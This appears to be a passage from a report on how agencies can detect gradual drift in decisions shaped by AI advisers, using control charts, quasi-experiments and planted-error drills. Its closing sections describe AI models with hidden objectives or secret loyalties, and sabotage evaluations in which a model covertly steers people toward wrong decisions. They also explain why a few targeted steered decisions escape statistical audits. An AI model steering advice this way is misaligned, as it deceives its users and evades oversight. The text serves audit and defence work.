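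The simplest marker is the long dash without spaces around it. Language models often use this form, but American press style puts spaces around the dash. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (Czuma, 2026) counted unspaced dashes in 146,239 press releases from members of the US Congress. Their frequency barely changed from 2021 to 2024, then roughly doubled in 2025. It also nearly doubled among the 224 offices present in every year, so new offices can't explain the rise. New staff in existing offices might explain it, since 2025 followed an election. The study also failed a preregistered check because too many place-and-date lines, which contain a dash, remained after cleaning. Czuma therefore calls the result exploratory, although later analyses suggest that these lines didn't cause the increase.

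| Study | What the latest figure measures | Latest figure | Before chatbots, or in a test without AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Share of sentences in UN press releases | 13.7% | 2.5% |
| Suvanto and colleagues | British statements with a flagged paragraph | 15.5% | 2.4% |
| Suvanto and colleagues | British statements flagged as a whole | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Atkinson and O'Bryan | Average share of text, US sources | 5% | Near zero |
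| Atkinson and O'Bryan | Average share of text, Chinese sources | 7% | Near zero |
| Czuma | Press releases with an unspaced long dash | 24.8% | About 13% |

These figures can't be ranked because a share of sentences is a different quantity from a share of documents with at least one flagged paragraph. Estimates also depend on the method. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) used a new technique based on changing word frequencies and estimated that 89% of papers were AI-assisted by the end of 2025, higher than every earlier estimate it cites.

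### Why AI wording doesn't prove AI influence

A caseworker may decide to refuse a licence, then ask the AI adviser to write the letter. Another may plan to grant a licence, change their mind after reading the adviser's recommendation, and type the refusal by hand. A detector of machine-written text would flag the first letter and pass the second, but the adviser influenced only the second decision, so only that one matters for drift.

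Text analysis is more useful for finding out whether an institution uses AI at all than for detecting drift in its decisions. At an agency where the AI adviser drafts every refusal, it would show AI use near 100% whether or not the refusal rate had drifted. Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest using changes in detector scores to choose which offices deserve interviews or a closer reading. They caution that the scores may reflect how a bureaucracy produces documents more than how its senior policymakers think.

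### The tariff formula of April 2025

Similar substance is no more conclusive than similar wording. In April 2025 the Trump administration announced "reciprocal" tariffs on most countries. The Office of the United States Trade Representative's *Reciprocal Tariff Calculations* describes them as the rates that would bring the US trade deficit with each country to zero. If m is the value of US goods imports from a country and x the value of US goods exports to it, the formula is

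tariff = (m − x) / (4 × 0.25 × m) = (m − x) / m

The 4 stands for how strongly tariffs reduce demand for imports, and the 0.25 for how much of a tariff reaches consumer prices. The two cancel out, as the National Taxpayers Union notes. A country that sells the United States $100 billion of goods and buys $40 billion would get 60%. Under the calculation Dawn reported, halving this gives the "discounted" rate of 30%. Axios' *How to read the White House's tariff formula* (2025) adds that the rate had a floor of 10% and that nothing in the formula represents actual trade barriers.

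Fortune (2025) cites reporting that users of the social network X soon noticed that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all gave a version of this formula when asked for an "easy" way to solve trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch uses the episode to illustrate how chatbots might influence a government, but calls the example "admittedly unprovable" and notes that their answers also included warnings that the formula was simplistic.

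The resemblance between the government's formula and the chatbots' answers is weak evidence that staff used a chatbot, because the formula is so simple. If four chatbots arrive at it independently, an official in a hurry could too. Suppose the chance that the government would choose this formula was 90% if its staff had asked a chatbot and 45% if they hadn't. Someone who started out thinking chatbot use was as likely as not should then put the odds of it at only two to one. The users also wrote their questions after the announcement, so they knew what answer they were looking for.

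The link between chatbots and the tariffs remains unproved, and there are other explanations. Confino (2025) reports that the trade office said it used this method because calculating the full effect of each country's trade policies was too "complex, if not impossible". The National Taxpayers Union cites news reports that the office had produced several formulas based on actual trade barriers and that the president chose the one based on deficits instead. If so, a chatbot could have supplied one of the options without determining the choice. Dated drafts and prompt logs could show whether the formula appeared in a memo before or after anyone asked a chatbot, but not why the president preferred it.

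### Where the records are missing

Freedom of information laws have so far revealed little about how senior officials use chatbots. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often uses chatbots for an hour or two a day. He enters unsorted thoughts, asks the chatbot to structure them and add two or three ideas, and usually repeats this four or five times. His ministry told AlgorithmWatch that he had used none in office. That can still be true if the ministry counts this thinking as private, but then the law would miss the use most likely to shape policy. The research ministry gave a similar answer about its own minister.

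The British government released seven AI prompts from Peter Kyle, then technology secretary. They included a request for podcasts to appear on and a question about why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The answer to the second could affect policy. The government refused broader requests, so nobody outside it knows whether these seven harmless-looking prompts are typical. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, has said publicly that he tried an AI tool on a pension bill and was astonished by what it offered, "even down to specific wording", but he did not name the tool.

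Some use of AI leaves no official record. AlgorithmWatch cites 2025 research which found that it was already widespread for officials to use generative AI on their own, often without documenting it. An agency's logs would cover its own advisory system but not a chatbot that a caseworker uses on their phone.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires systems it classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12). The provider and the organisation using the system must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise (Articles 19 and 26). The provider must also keep technical documentation for ten years after the system reaches the market (Article 18).

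None of these duties applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the four articles without changing them.

| High-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as asylum decisions and public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
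| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

An older system is one already in use when the rules for its category take effect. It has to comply sooner only if its design changes significantly.

These rules may not apply to the licensing agency's adviser. Annex III doesn't name business licences, and the Omnibus uses tools that assess permit or licence applications to illustrate bias in "other AI systems", which suggests that its drafters didn't regard them all as high-risk. Even if the adviser is covered, Article 12 concerns events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, and doesn't require a record of the caseworker's first judgment or of edits to a letter.

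American law puts more emphasis on disclosing which systems exist. Federal agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses. Atkinson and O'Bryan note that the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and national-security uses are exempt, and that auditors have found inventories incomplete or inaccurate. An inventory entry can show that an agency uses an advisory system, but not what the system recommended in a particular case. The Federal Records Act requires agencies to document their decisions, and how long they must keep the records depends on the type.

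### Can six months of logs reveal four years of drift?

An agency that deletes its logs after the EU's six-month minimum would have no record of the advice from years one to three to compare with year four. The documentation that the provider keeps for ten years would help establish which version was in use, but it wouldn't contain the recommendations on individual files. If an older public system starts logging only in August 2030, the agency could make a four-year comparison no earlier than August 2034, and only if it had kept its logs far longer than the minimum.

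Storage is cheap enough for the agency to keep every record for five years. At one megabyte per record, 20,000 applications a year would take 100 gigabytes over that period, less than many phones hold. The agency could also keep monthly totals indefinitely, such as how often caseworkers refused after advice to refuse. Totals contain less personal information, but analysts can use them to answer only the questions someone thought of in advance. If nobody had counted applicants with old fines separately in year one, no later analyst could recover that figure after the files were deleted.

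### Objections from privacy and candour

Keeping records for a long time puts applicants at risk, because the records may contain details of their health, finances and past offences. The agency can reduce this risk by replacing names with codes and restricting access, but a detailed file may still identify someone. The European Union's Omnibus lets organisations process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect bias, including in systems that aren't high-risk, if this is strictly necessary and other data won't do. It also requires them to delete that data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. An agency that wants to study drift over several years therefore has to justify a long enough retention period at the start.

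Caseworkers may also object because a log of every pause and edit can become a tool for monitoring them, which would hurt morale. If they know that managers watch edit distance, they will change a few harmless words in each letter and ruin the measure. A separate audit team could hold the individual records and give managers only agency totals, with a rule against using the individual records in performance reviews.

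The candour objection to keeping records of prompts is that officials need to test bad ideas in private. A minister who expects to see their prompts in the newspaper may stop asking awkward questions, or ask them on a personal phone. This is a good argument against publishing prompts immediately but a weaker one against keeping them, since a ministry can seal them for years while an independent auditor checks how officials used them. The objection is also weak for routine licensing decisions, where officials owe applicants reasons anyway.

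Recording decisions also slows people down. AlgorithmWatch expects busy officials to complain about this and replies that such friction is an integral part of democracy. That reply is more convincing when the friction is small, which is a reason to keep detailed records on a random tenth of files rather than require a long form for every file.

Sealing the records may not persuade everyone to stop using private chatbots, but text analysis could help an agency estimate how much AI use goes unlogged. If the logs show that 100 of its 1,000 internal memos began as AI drafts, but a detector with a known error of a few percentage points estimates 300, staff are probably getting a lot of unrecorded help from AI.

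## Finding gradual change without an experiment

An agency that has never randomly withheld advice can still learn something from its ordinary decisions. It has to find out whether the pattern of decisions has changed and, separately, whether the adviser caused the change. Counting refusals is enough to show a change. To find the cause, the agency has to compare its decisions with ones the adviser didn't affect, and every such comparison depends on an assumption the agency can only partly check.

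### Last year or the year before adoption?

The licensing agency can compare each year with the one before it (a rolling baseline) or with the last year before it adopted the adviser (a fixed baseline). The standard error of either comparison is about 0.4 percentage points, and a change has to be roughly twice that size to count as real.

| Year | Refusal rate | Change from the previous year | Change from the year before adoption |
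|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5% | 0.5 points (1.2 standard errors) | 0.5 points (1.2 standard errors) |
| 2 | 21.0% | 0.5 (1.2) | 1.0 (2.5) |
| 3 | 21.5% | 0.5 (1.2) | 1.5 (3.7) |
| 4 | 22.0% | 0.5 (1.2) | 2.0 (4.9) |

With the rolling baseline, no single year stands out. Real figures would be noisier, and random variation would push at least one of the four annual changes over the threshold about seven times in ten. But the unusually high year then becomes the next baseline, so the following change tends to look small, and managers can easily dismiss the rise as a blip.

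If the year before adoption was unusually lenient, a fixed baseline taken from that year will make every later comparison overstate the rise. Averaging three pre-adoption years reduces the baseline's error from 0.28 to 0.16 points. A fixed baseline also goes out of date as the law changes. The agency could then have a panel decide a sample of the old files again under the new law and shift the baseline by the difference.

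### The cumulative-sum chart

Waiting for annual figures also wastes time. German regulators compare each hospital's annual results with national targets, and up to a year and a half can pass between a patient's treatment and any intervention. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, tested a faster method on Bavarian hospitals, the cumulative-sum or CUSUM chart. It keeps a running total of small excesses:

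S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − baseline − allowance)

Here x(t) is the refusal rate in month t. The agency subtracts the 20% baseline and a small allowance from x(t), then adds the result to last month's total. The allowance keeps ordinary variation from building up. If the total falls below zero, the agency resets it to zero. If the total rises above a chosen threshold, the chart gives an alarm.

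The usual allowance is half the shift the agency wants to detect. According to lecture slides by Bourazas (2026), *Statistical Process Control*, this detects that shift fastest for a given rate of false alarms. The agency decides about 1,667 applications a month, so the standard error of a monthly refusal rate is roughly one percentage point. To detect a one-point rise, it could use an allowance of 0.5 points and a threshold of 5. The table uses invented monthly rates and starts with a total of 0.4 carried over from October of year one.

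| Month | Refusal rate | Rate minus 20.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| November, year 1 | 19.7% | −0.8 | 0 |
| December | 21.2% | +0.7 | 0.7 |
| January, year 2 | 20.2% | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| February | 21.9% | +1.4 | 1.8 |
| March | 20.6% | +0.1 | 1.9 |
| April | 19.8% | −0.7 | 1.2 |
| May | 22.1% | +1.6 | 2.8 |
| June | 21.4% | +0.9 | 3.7 |
| July | 20.3% | −0.2 | 3.5 |
| August | 21.7% | +1.2 | 4.7 |
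| September | 21.3% | +0.8 | 5.5 (alarm) |

An ordinary control chart, which flags any month more than three standard errors from the baseline, would have flagged none. Chance variation in the data could make the CUSUM alarm come earlier or later, but it would usually come before the end of year two. An annual comparison with the fixed baseline would have about a 70% chance of detecting the rise at the end of year two. So the CUSUM chart detects the rise some months sooner, but most of the improvement over year-on-year comparisons comes from keeping the baseline fixed.

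Statisticians measure a chart's speed and reliability by its average run length, the average number of observations before an alarm. With these settings and a stable refusal rate, a chart that looks only for rises gives a false alarm about once every 930 months (77 years), which means a roughly 5% chance of one over four years. The chart would take an average of 10.4 months to detect a sudden one-point rise, according to figures from the software company SigmaXL. Starting the total at half the threshold instead of zero cuts this to 6.4 months if the rise is present from the start, with slightly more false alarms. That would suit the first months after adoption. Since drift can also lower refusals, the agency needs a second chart for falls, which doubles the number of false alarms.

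These run lengths assume that the baseline is exactly right. If the agency estimated it from a single year that happened to be one standard error too lenient, the average time between false alarms would fall from 77 years to less than ten.

Hubig and colleagues set the threshold by simulation, which is easier to explain to managers than an average run length. The agency would:

1. Simulate four years of monthly refusals at a constant 20%, many thousands of times.
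2. Run the chart on each simulated history without an alarm threshold.
3. Record the highest total that each history reaches.
4. Set the threshold at the level that only 5% of the histories exceed.

Hubig and colleagues update their charts after every patient instead of every month. The weight for each result is a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of its probability at the worse rate divided by its probability at the baseline rate. If an agency wanted to detect a rise in its refusal rate from 20% to 22%, each refusal would add log(0.22/0.20), or 0.095, and each grant would add log(0.78/0.80), or −0.025. The total then tends to fall when the true rate is 20% and rise when it is 22%.

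### When adjustment hides the drift

A chart of raw refusals will also give an alarm if applications get weaker. To prevent this, the agency can build a statistical model from decisions made before adoption and use it to predict the chance that each new applicant would have been refused before adoption. It can then replace the fixed 20% with the average prediction for the month.

Adjustment can bring a chart's false-alarm rate much closer to its intended value. In a simulation in *Risk-adjusted zero-inflated Poisson CUSUM charts for monitoring influenza surveillance data*, unadjusted charts that should have given one false alarm per 400 normal observations gave one per 267 in one scenario and one per 443 in another. Adjusted charts stayed close to 400. The threshold may still need to be reset when the mix of cases changes. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted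 CUSUM charts*, ran more than 100,000 scenarios based on heart surgery and found that a changing mix of patients considerably altered the false-alarm rate even of adjusted charts.

A more serious problem arises if the adviser changes how caseworkers record applicants' characteristics. Suppose that before adoption, caseworkers recorded 10% of applicants as having failed to disclose something. They refused 38% of these applicants and 18% of the rest, or 20% overall. The adviser's summaries then start describing blank answers as failures to disclose, and caseworkers copy the phrase into the file. By year four they record non-disclosure for 20% of applicants, although the applicants are no different. The model now predicts a refusal rate of 0.2 × 38% + 0.8 × 18%, or 22%. The actual rate is also 22%, so the adjusted chart stays flat and the whole drift looks like a change in the applicants.

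The agency can avoid this by adjusting only for facts that the adviser can't affect, such as the applicant's original answers on the form. For characteristics that require judgment, a few people could code a sample of files from both periods without seeing the dates or the adviser's summaries. The agency should also keep the prediction model fixed. If it retrains the model every year on the latest decisions, the model's predictions will come to include the drift, which recreates the rolling baseline in a less visible form.

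### Projecting the old trend

Once the agency knows that refusals have risen, the simplest way to look for a cause is an interrupted time series. It fits a trend to the months before adoption and measures how far later months depart from it:

x(t) = a + b × t + c × A(t) + d × m(t)

A(t) is 0 before adoption and 1 afterwards, and m(t) is the number of months since adoption. The trend before adoption is b, any jump at adoption is c, and the change in slope afterwards is d. A slow push toward refusal would appear mainly in d.

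The method assumes that the old trend would have continued without the adviser. A recession or a stricter law would break that assumption, and such a coincidence is more likely when the drift is slow, because many other things can change in four years. A sudden jump in the month of adoption has fewer other possible explanations.

Projection is also imprecise. With two years of monthly figures from before adoption, the projected refusal rate for year four has a standard error of about 1.6 points, nearly as large as the drift. Five years of earlier figures reduce the error to roughly 0.55 points. The agency could get a much smaller error by assuming a flat trend, but that assumes refusals weren't already rising.

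### Comparing offices that adopted at different times

If a recession affects every office, an office without the adviser shows how much refusals would have risen anyway. Suppose a neighbouring agency of the same size doesn't adopt the adviser until after year four, and its refusal rate rises from 20% to 20.5% over the period. A difference-in-differences comparison subtracts that change from the licensing agency's own:

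(22 − 20) − (20.5 − 20) = 1.5 points

The standard error, counting only chance variation in the four rates, is about 0.57 points.

This approach assumes parallel trends, meaning that both offices' refusal rates would have changed by the same amount without the adviser. It fails if, for example, the first office bought the adviser because its workload was growing and its staff had already become stricter. The usual check is whether the two rates moved together before adoption. But comparing their year-on-year changes also has a standard error of 0.57 points, so the check can't reliably rule out an earlier divergence of half a point a year, which is the size of the suspected drift. The check is much more useful with dozens of offices.

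Staggered adoption, in which offices start in different years, can also hide effects that grow over time. Suppose one office adopts in year one and its rate rises by half a point every year. A second adopts in year three, and its rate rises by half a point that year. Comparing their changes in year three gives an estimated effect of zero, because the first office is still drifting. The comparison group has to include only offices that haven't yet adopted, so no comparison is possible once the last office adopts. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) warns that such designs are particularly vulnerable to errors in their assumptions because nobody randomised who received the algorithm.

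### Risk scores in Virginia and Kentucky

Virginia introduced risk scores for some crimes but not others, which gave researchers a comparison group. For drug, theft and fraud offences, the state used the scores to recommend alternatives to jail or prison for low-risk offenders. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared eligible and ineligible defendants in the two years before and after the change, and found no net effect on the share of eligible defendants who were incarcerated. Yet defendants just below the cutoff for recommending diversion were six percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those just above it. Judges had become more lenient with some people and harsher with others, much as in the Wisconsin bail trial. Despite the lack of a net effect, there was also a relative rise of four percentage points in incarceration for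 defendants under 23.

Virginia also introduced a score for sex offenders that could only lengthen the recommended sentence. Among people convicted of rape, the incarceration rate fell by five percentage points and sentences became about 24% shorter. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score gave judges political cover for leniency. Someone who audited only the score's rules would have predicted the opposite effect.

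The design's assumption was fairly well supported. Eligible and ineligible defendants showed no sign of diverging before the reform, and other comparison groups gave similar results. However, the same judges sentenced both kinds of defendant. If the scores had gradually changed a judge's general idea of a fair sentence, both groups would have moved, and the comparison would have cancelled out the change.

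A study of bail decisions in Kentucky found a larger effect, but its comparison is less secure. Judges there already had access to risk levels when a law in June 2011 recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk cases. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used high-risk cases as the comparison group in about 131,000 bail decisions. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk cases, from a starting level of 31%.

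The same law, which ran to about 150 pages, required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so Albright left those offences out. It also required judges to consider the risk levels, which they had previously been free to ignore. From how judges treated cases around another cutoff, Albright estimated that they had already used the levels in about 80% of cases, and concluded that the recommendations themselves increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. The data from before the law covered less than three months, which is enough to make a sudden 15-point jump convincing but would be far too little to show that a rise of half a point a year had begun with the adviser.

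### Updates and outages

A vendor outage can create a comparison by accident. If the adviser is down for a week, caseworkers decide about 385 files without it, and the agency can compare them with files from the weeks before and after. This works only if the outage is unrelated to the files. The comparison fails if the system crashes in the busiest weeks, or if caseworkers put difficult applications aside until the adviser returns. If they put those applications aside, the refusal rate falls during the outage because the doubtful files have not been decided yet.

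The agency can also learn very little from a single outage, since the refusal rate among 385 files has a standard error of two percentage points. Like randomly withheld advice, an outage does not reveal any lasting change in caseworkers' unaided decisions.

An agency can compare decisions before and after the known date of an update, assuming nothing else relevant changed at the same time. Albright describes research by Hausman on US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, where release rates fell by 50% after the agency's software stopped recommending release. The software's risk predictions changed at the same time, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. Vendors often bundle changes like this, and an agency may follow an update with new training or guidance.

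The agency can better detect an update's effect on decisions by running the old and new versions on every file from the months before and after it, then looking at the files where they disagree. Suppose the versions disagree on 3% of files, always because the new one recommends refusal. Caseworkers refuse 30% of about 150 such files in the three months before the update, and 50% of another 150 in the three months after. That 20-point difference is 3.6 times its standard error, but it adds only 0.6 points to the overall refusal rate, where it would be too small to detect. If refusals rose by as much on files where the versions agree, something other than the update would be responsible. The agency's contract should guarantee continued access to the old version so that it can make this comparison.

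### When every office adopts at once

A ministry that gives every office the adviser on the same day has no late adopters to use as a comparison, but it can still compare kinds of decision, as the researchers did in Virginia and Kentucky. If the adviser is used for new licences but not renewals, renewals can serve as the comparison group. As in Virginia, this comparison could understate the drift, because caseworkers who have grown stricter about new applicants may treat renewals more strictly too.

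If nobody recorded the period before adoption, the agency can't recover the total change, but it can track some of the adviser's influence. Stevenson and Doleac repeated their comparison of defendants on either side of the cutoff for successive two-year periods, all after adoption. The gap in sentences was largest at the start, and in most later periods it was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of low-risk defendants whom judges kept out of jail or prison also fell, from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% later. The licensing agency could make the same comparison if its adviser recommends refusal above a certain score and staff don't nudge scores across that cutoff.

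Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say that the decline in Virginia should ease fears of automation bias. The decline is evidence that judges didn't come to follow the recommendations more closely. But the gap at a cutoff can't reveal a general shift, because if caseworkers became stricter with everyone, refusals would rise on both sides of the cutoff. To look for a general shift, the agency could ask a panel to decide files from year one and year four with the dates and results removed. If the panel would refuse the same share of both sets but the caseworkers refused more in year four, the caseworkers have become stricter.

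Having few decisions to study is a harder problem than lacking a baseline. Hubig and colleagues simulated hospitals with 7, 42 and 105 relevant patients a year, and most of their charts had little power to detect worse care within a year. The best detection rate was above 99%, but that was for a common problem whose odds tripled, raising its rate from 19% to about 42%. A ministry that decides 30 large and dissimilar applications a year can't detect a drift of two percentage points with any chart. It could instead count things that recur within each decision, such as which options the briefing lists, and treat a change in them as a reason to read the files.

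### Hundreds of charts

An agency that tracks only its overall refusal rate will miss changes that cancel out between groups. Monitoring many groups and decision types separately can reveal these changes, but it also produces frequent false alarms. Suppose the agency runs 300 charts for different groups of applicants and types of decision, each set to detect both rises and falls. With the settings above, each chart gives a false alarm about once in 465 months, so together they give about eight a year.

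Raising the threshold reduces false alarms much more than it delays real ones. Going from 5 to 8 standard errors would reduce false alarms to about one every 32 months in total, while the average time to detect a shift of one standard error would grow from 10 months to 16. But for a small group, one standard error is a large shift. If 5% of applicants have old fines, the agency sees about 83 such applicants a month, and the standard error of their refusal rate is more than four percentage points.

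For an annual review of all 300 measures, the Bonferroni correction would require a result that chance produces less than 0.017% of the time, which would miss most slow changes. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the share of alarms that are false instead of guarding against even one false alarm. The agency ranks the measures from lowest to highest p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if nothing had changed. It then finds the last measure whose p-value is below its rank divided by 300, times 10%, and investigates that measure and all those before it. The threshold for the tenth measure, for example, is 0.33%. On average, no more than about a tenth of the flagged measures should be false alarms, as long as the measures are independent or tend to move together.

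The agency could also choose a few main measures in advance, such as the overall refusal rate and the refusal rate for people with old fines, and set a lower alarm threshold for them. It would then treat an alarm on any other chart as a lead to check against the following months' files.

### Where to set the alarm

Documentation from the software company SAS lists three ways to design a CUSUM chart. An agency can choose the average run lengths it wants, choose the error probabilities, or weigh the consequences of different mistakes. The last is the most useful here, because a false alarm leads to an inquiry, while a missed change can leave decisions altered for years. The table shows the trade-off for a single chart that looks for rises, tested on a sudden one-point rise.

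| Threshold, in points | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the rise | Extra refusals before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 years | 6.4 months | 107 |
| 4 | 28 years | 8.4 months | 140 |
| 5 | 77 years | 10.4 months | 173 |
| 8 | About 1,600 years | 16.3 months | 272 |

If such a rise happens once a decade, lowering the threshold from 5 to 3 would cause about one more unnecessary inquiry per decade and prevent about 66 extra refusals. Most agencies should accept that trade-off for their main measures, even though 5 is a common textbook setting. Gradual drift takes longer to detect than a sudden rise of the same final size. The software package documented in Knoth (2024), *Statistical Process Control*, can calculate the delay for a steady trend.

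Managers pay for an unnecessary inquiry out of their own budget, while the applicants harmed by a late alarm don't know there was anything to detect. Managers will therefore tend to prefer a high threshold and may want to raise it after the first false alarm. An agency can guard against this by having an outside auditor approve the threshold before monitoring begins.

The agency can also reduce the work false alarms create by running some basic checks before opening a full inquiry. In the first week, it could check for changes in the law and the applicants, and rerun its fixed test files to see whether the advice has changed. If those checks don't explain the rise, it could start withholding advice on a random share of new files.

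## Red-team tests for deliberate steering and unchecked advice

Control charts and randomly withheld advice work best when an adviser pushes many decisions in the same direction. For example, an unintended bias against people with old fines affects all their files, so the licensing agency can find it by comparing enough of them. A hidden objective is an undisclosed aim built into a model that affects its advice, such as favouring one company. It might affect only the few decisions that matter to whoever it serves, so these methods may miss it.

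Suppose one large firm dominates a licensed trade, and ten of the agency's 20,000 applications a year come from would-be competitors. The adviser recommends refusing all ten, and caseworkers wrongly refuse five as a result. Those five refusals could protect the firm's position for years, but they raise the refusal rate by only 0.025 percentage points, about a tenth of its ordinary sampling error. An auditor who checks 100 random refusals has roughly an 11% chance of including one of the five, and that refusal would probably look defensible.

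*AI Integrity*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, ranks systematic ideological bias as the least worrying kind of tampering because standard tests detect it fairly easily, and treats secret loyalties as more serious. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a specific actor's interests without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. It also reports that a publicly deployed model consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This shows that a model can give one person's views special weight without telling its users, though it doesn't prove that anyone intended the behaviour.

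The agency can narrow the search by asking who would gain from steering its decisions, perhaps the vendor, the ministry or the largest licence holders. It could then run paired-question audits on files that affect their interests, for example by submitting two versions of a file that differ only in whether the applicant would compete with the dominant firm. But steered advice can do damage only if caseworkers accept it, so the agency should test its staff as well as the software.

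### Planting errors in the advice

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose that organisations secretly insert mistakes into AI advice and see whether users catch them. They compare this with the fake scam emails that many companies send to their own employees. At the licensing agency, it could work like this:

1. An audit team selects files on which the written rules allow only one answer, and two senior caseworkers confirm that answer without seeing any advice.
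2. The team replaces the adviser's recommendation with a wrong one and leaves the contrary evidence in the file.
3. A caseworker decides the application as usual, but the software holds back the letter.
4. The team records the decision and tells the caseworker about the planted error the same day.
5. The applicant receives the decision that the senior caseworkers agreed on in step 1.
6. The team removes the false advice and the test decision from the archive, so that they can't influence later cases or the adviser's training.

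The fifth step protects applicants even if every caseworker accepts the error. The team should also leave urgent files out of the test. Hunter and colleagues suggest letting some staff suspend the exercise in an emergency. Where a mistake could be catastrophic, as in nuclear command, they would run it only in a training environment. They also recommend starting with a simple warning when someone misses an error, and explaining afterwards why the test took place. Otherwise staff may become anxious, reject good advice or switch to an unmonitored chatbot.

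These are sensible precautions, but Hunter and colleagues present no trial results. They outline an experiment with about 150 medical students that would test whether the exercise reduces overreliance.

As in the flight-simulator experiment, the acceptance rate needs a comparison group, so the team should also give the same files to colleagues who get no advice.

### Why 240 planted errors are enough

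In the earlier model of growing trust, caseworkers gave way to slanted advice 37.5% of the time in year three and 50% in year four. If they respond to planted errors in the same way, the usual sample-size formula gives the number needed in each year for an 80% chance of detecting the rise:

n = 7.85 × (0.375 × 0.625 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.125² ≈ 243

That is about 240 planted errors per round, or six per caseworker. If two senior caseworkers spend half an hour each on every file, checking the answers takes 240 hours.

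The same growth in trust raises the refusal rate by only half a point, from 21.5% to 22%. To detect that with the same power, the agency would need about 107,000 files for each year, more than five times as many as it receives. Caseworkers see slanted advice on only 800 of the 20,000 files, or one in 25, so a 12.5-point change on those files becomes a half-point change overall. The number of files needed grows with the square of that dilution. Planted errors avoid the dilution because each one is a case where bad advice could change the decision.

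The formula treats the responses as independent, although each caseworker supplies six. This matters less if the same people take part in both rounds, because lasting differences between them mostly cancel out. The frequency of planted errors is a harder constraint. In a medical example, Hunter and colleagues suggest altering one AI-drafted email in a thousand. At that rate, the agency would plant 20 errors a year and need 12 years to complete one round. To complete a round in one year, it would have to plant an error in roughly one of every 83 files.

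### False threats in airport baggage

Airports have tested baggage screeners with false threats for years. Their software projects stored images of guns, bombs and knives onto X-rays of passengers' bags (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Many countries require these tests. Screeners who spot a false threat learn at once that it was a test, and those whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*).

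Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones, which they tend to miss when targets are rare. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and only 10% of the ordinary displays contained one. The researchers added 50 displays with feedback, either in one block or scattered through the task. Both methods significantly increased the share of real Ts that students found, while false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Students also searched for about a quarter of a second longer before deciding there was no T.

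In a second experiment, students looked for both Ts and Os. How much they improved on each letter depended on how often the planted targets were that letter. A later experiment indicated that planted targets helped by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the benefit.

Planting errors therefore changes the behaviour it measures. The effect would probably be smaller at the agency than in the laboratory, where the planted Ts raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. The agency's 240 planted errors would raise the share of files on which caseworkers see bad advice from 4% to about 5%. But if every planted error were a wrong date, caseworkers might get better at checking dates but not at noticing missing references.

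The errors also have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that visible flaws and implausible scenes in some threat images could make the system less effective. Similarly, a caseworker might recognize a test recommendation by its unusual style.

### Obvious errors and subtle ones

A planted error has to be demonstrably wrong, or the agency can't fairly count accepting it as a mistake. That rules out borderline files, where much of the drift may arise. A caseworker who always notices when the advice mixes up two applicants may still follow advice to refuse someone over a recent fine, because resisting that advice takes an independent view of how much a fine should count, not just attention.

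Hunter and colleagues suggest using mistakes of varying severity when nobody knows in advance how serious a mistake staff ought to catch. At the agency, an obvious mistake might be citing another applicant's conviction, and a subtler one might be omitting the rule that old fines don't count. A test that used only obvious mistakes would miss a rise in acceptance that was limited to subtle ones. For borderline files, the agency can use the experiment on archived cases described earlier, which compares decisions made with slanted advice to those made with no advice and doesn't need a correct answer.

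### Experiments with an AI that steers on purpose

Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024) describes an early test of whether a model could lead people to bad decisions without arousing suspicion. Participants made fictional business decisions that involved more information than they could absorb without an AI. Some used a model that tried, with varying aggressiveness, to steer them toward the wrong decision, and others used one that didn't try to influence them. People with the most aggressive model were less likely to decide correctly, but they also found it more suspicious. The subtler versions had no statistically significant effect.

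Many participants noticed the steering or discovered it when they checked the model's work. Others seemed to accept the advice without question, so Anthropic could not tell whether the model had been skilful or the participants careless. That distinction matters less to an institution, because the decision changes either way. The experiment was small and artificial, and its models are now more than two years old, so its null result for subtle steering is weak evidence about current advisers.

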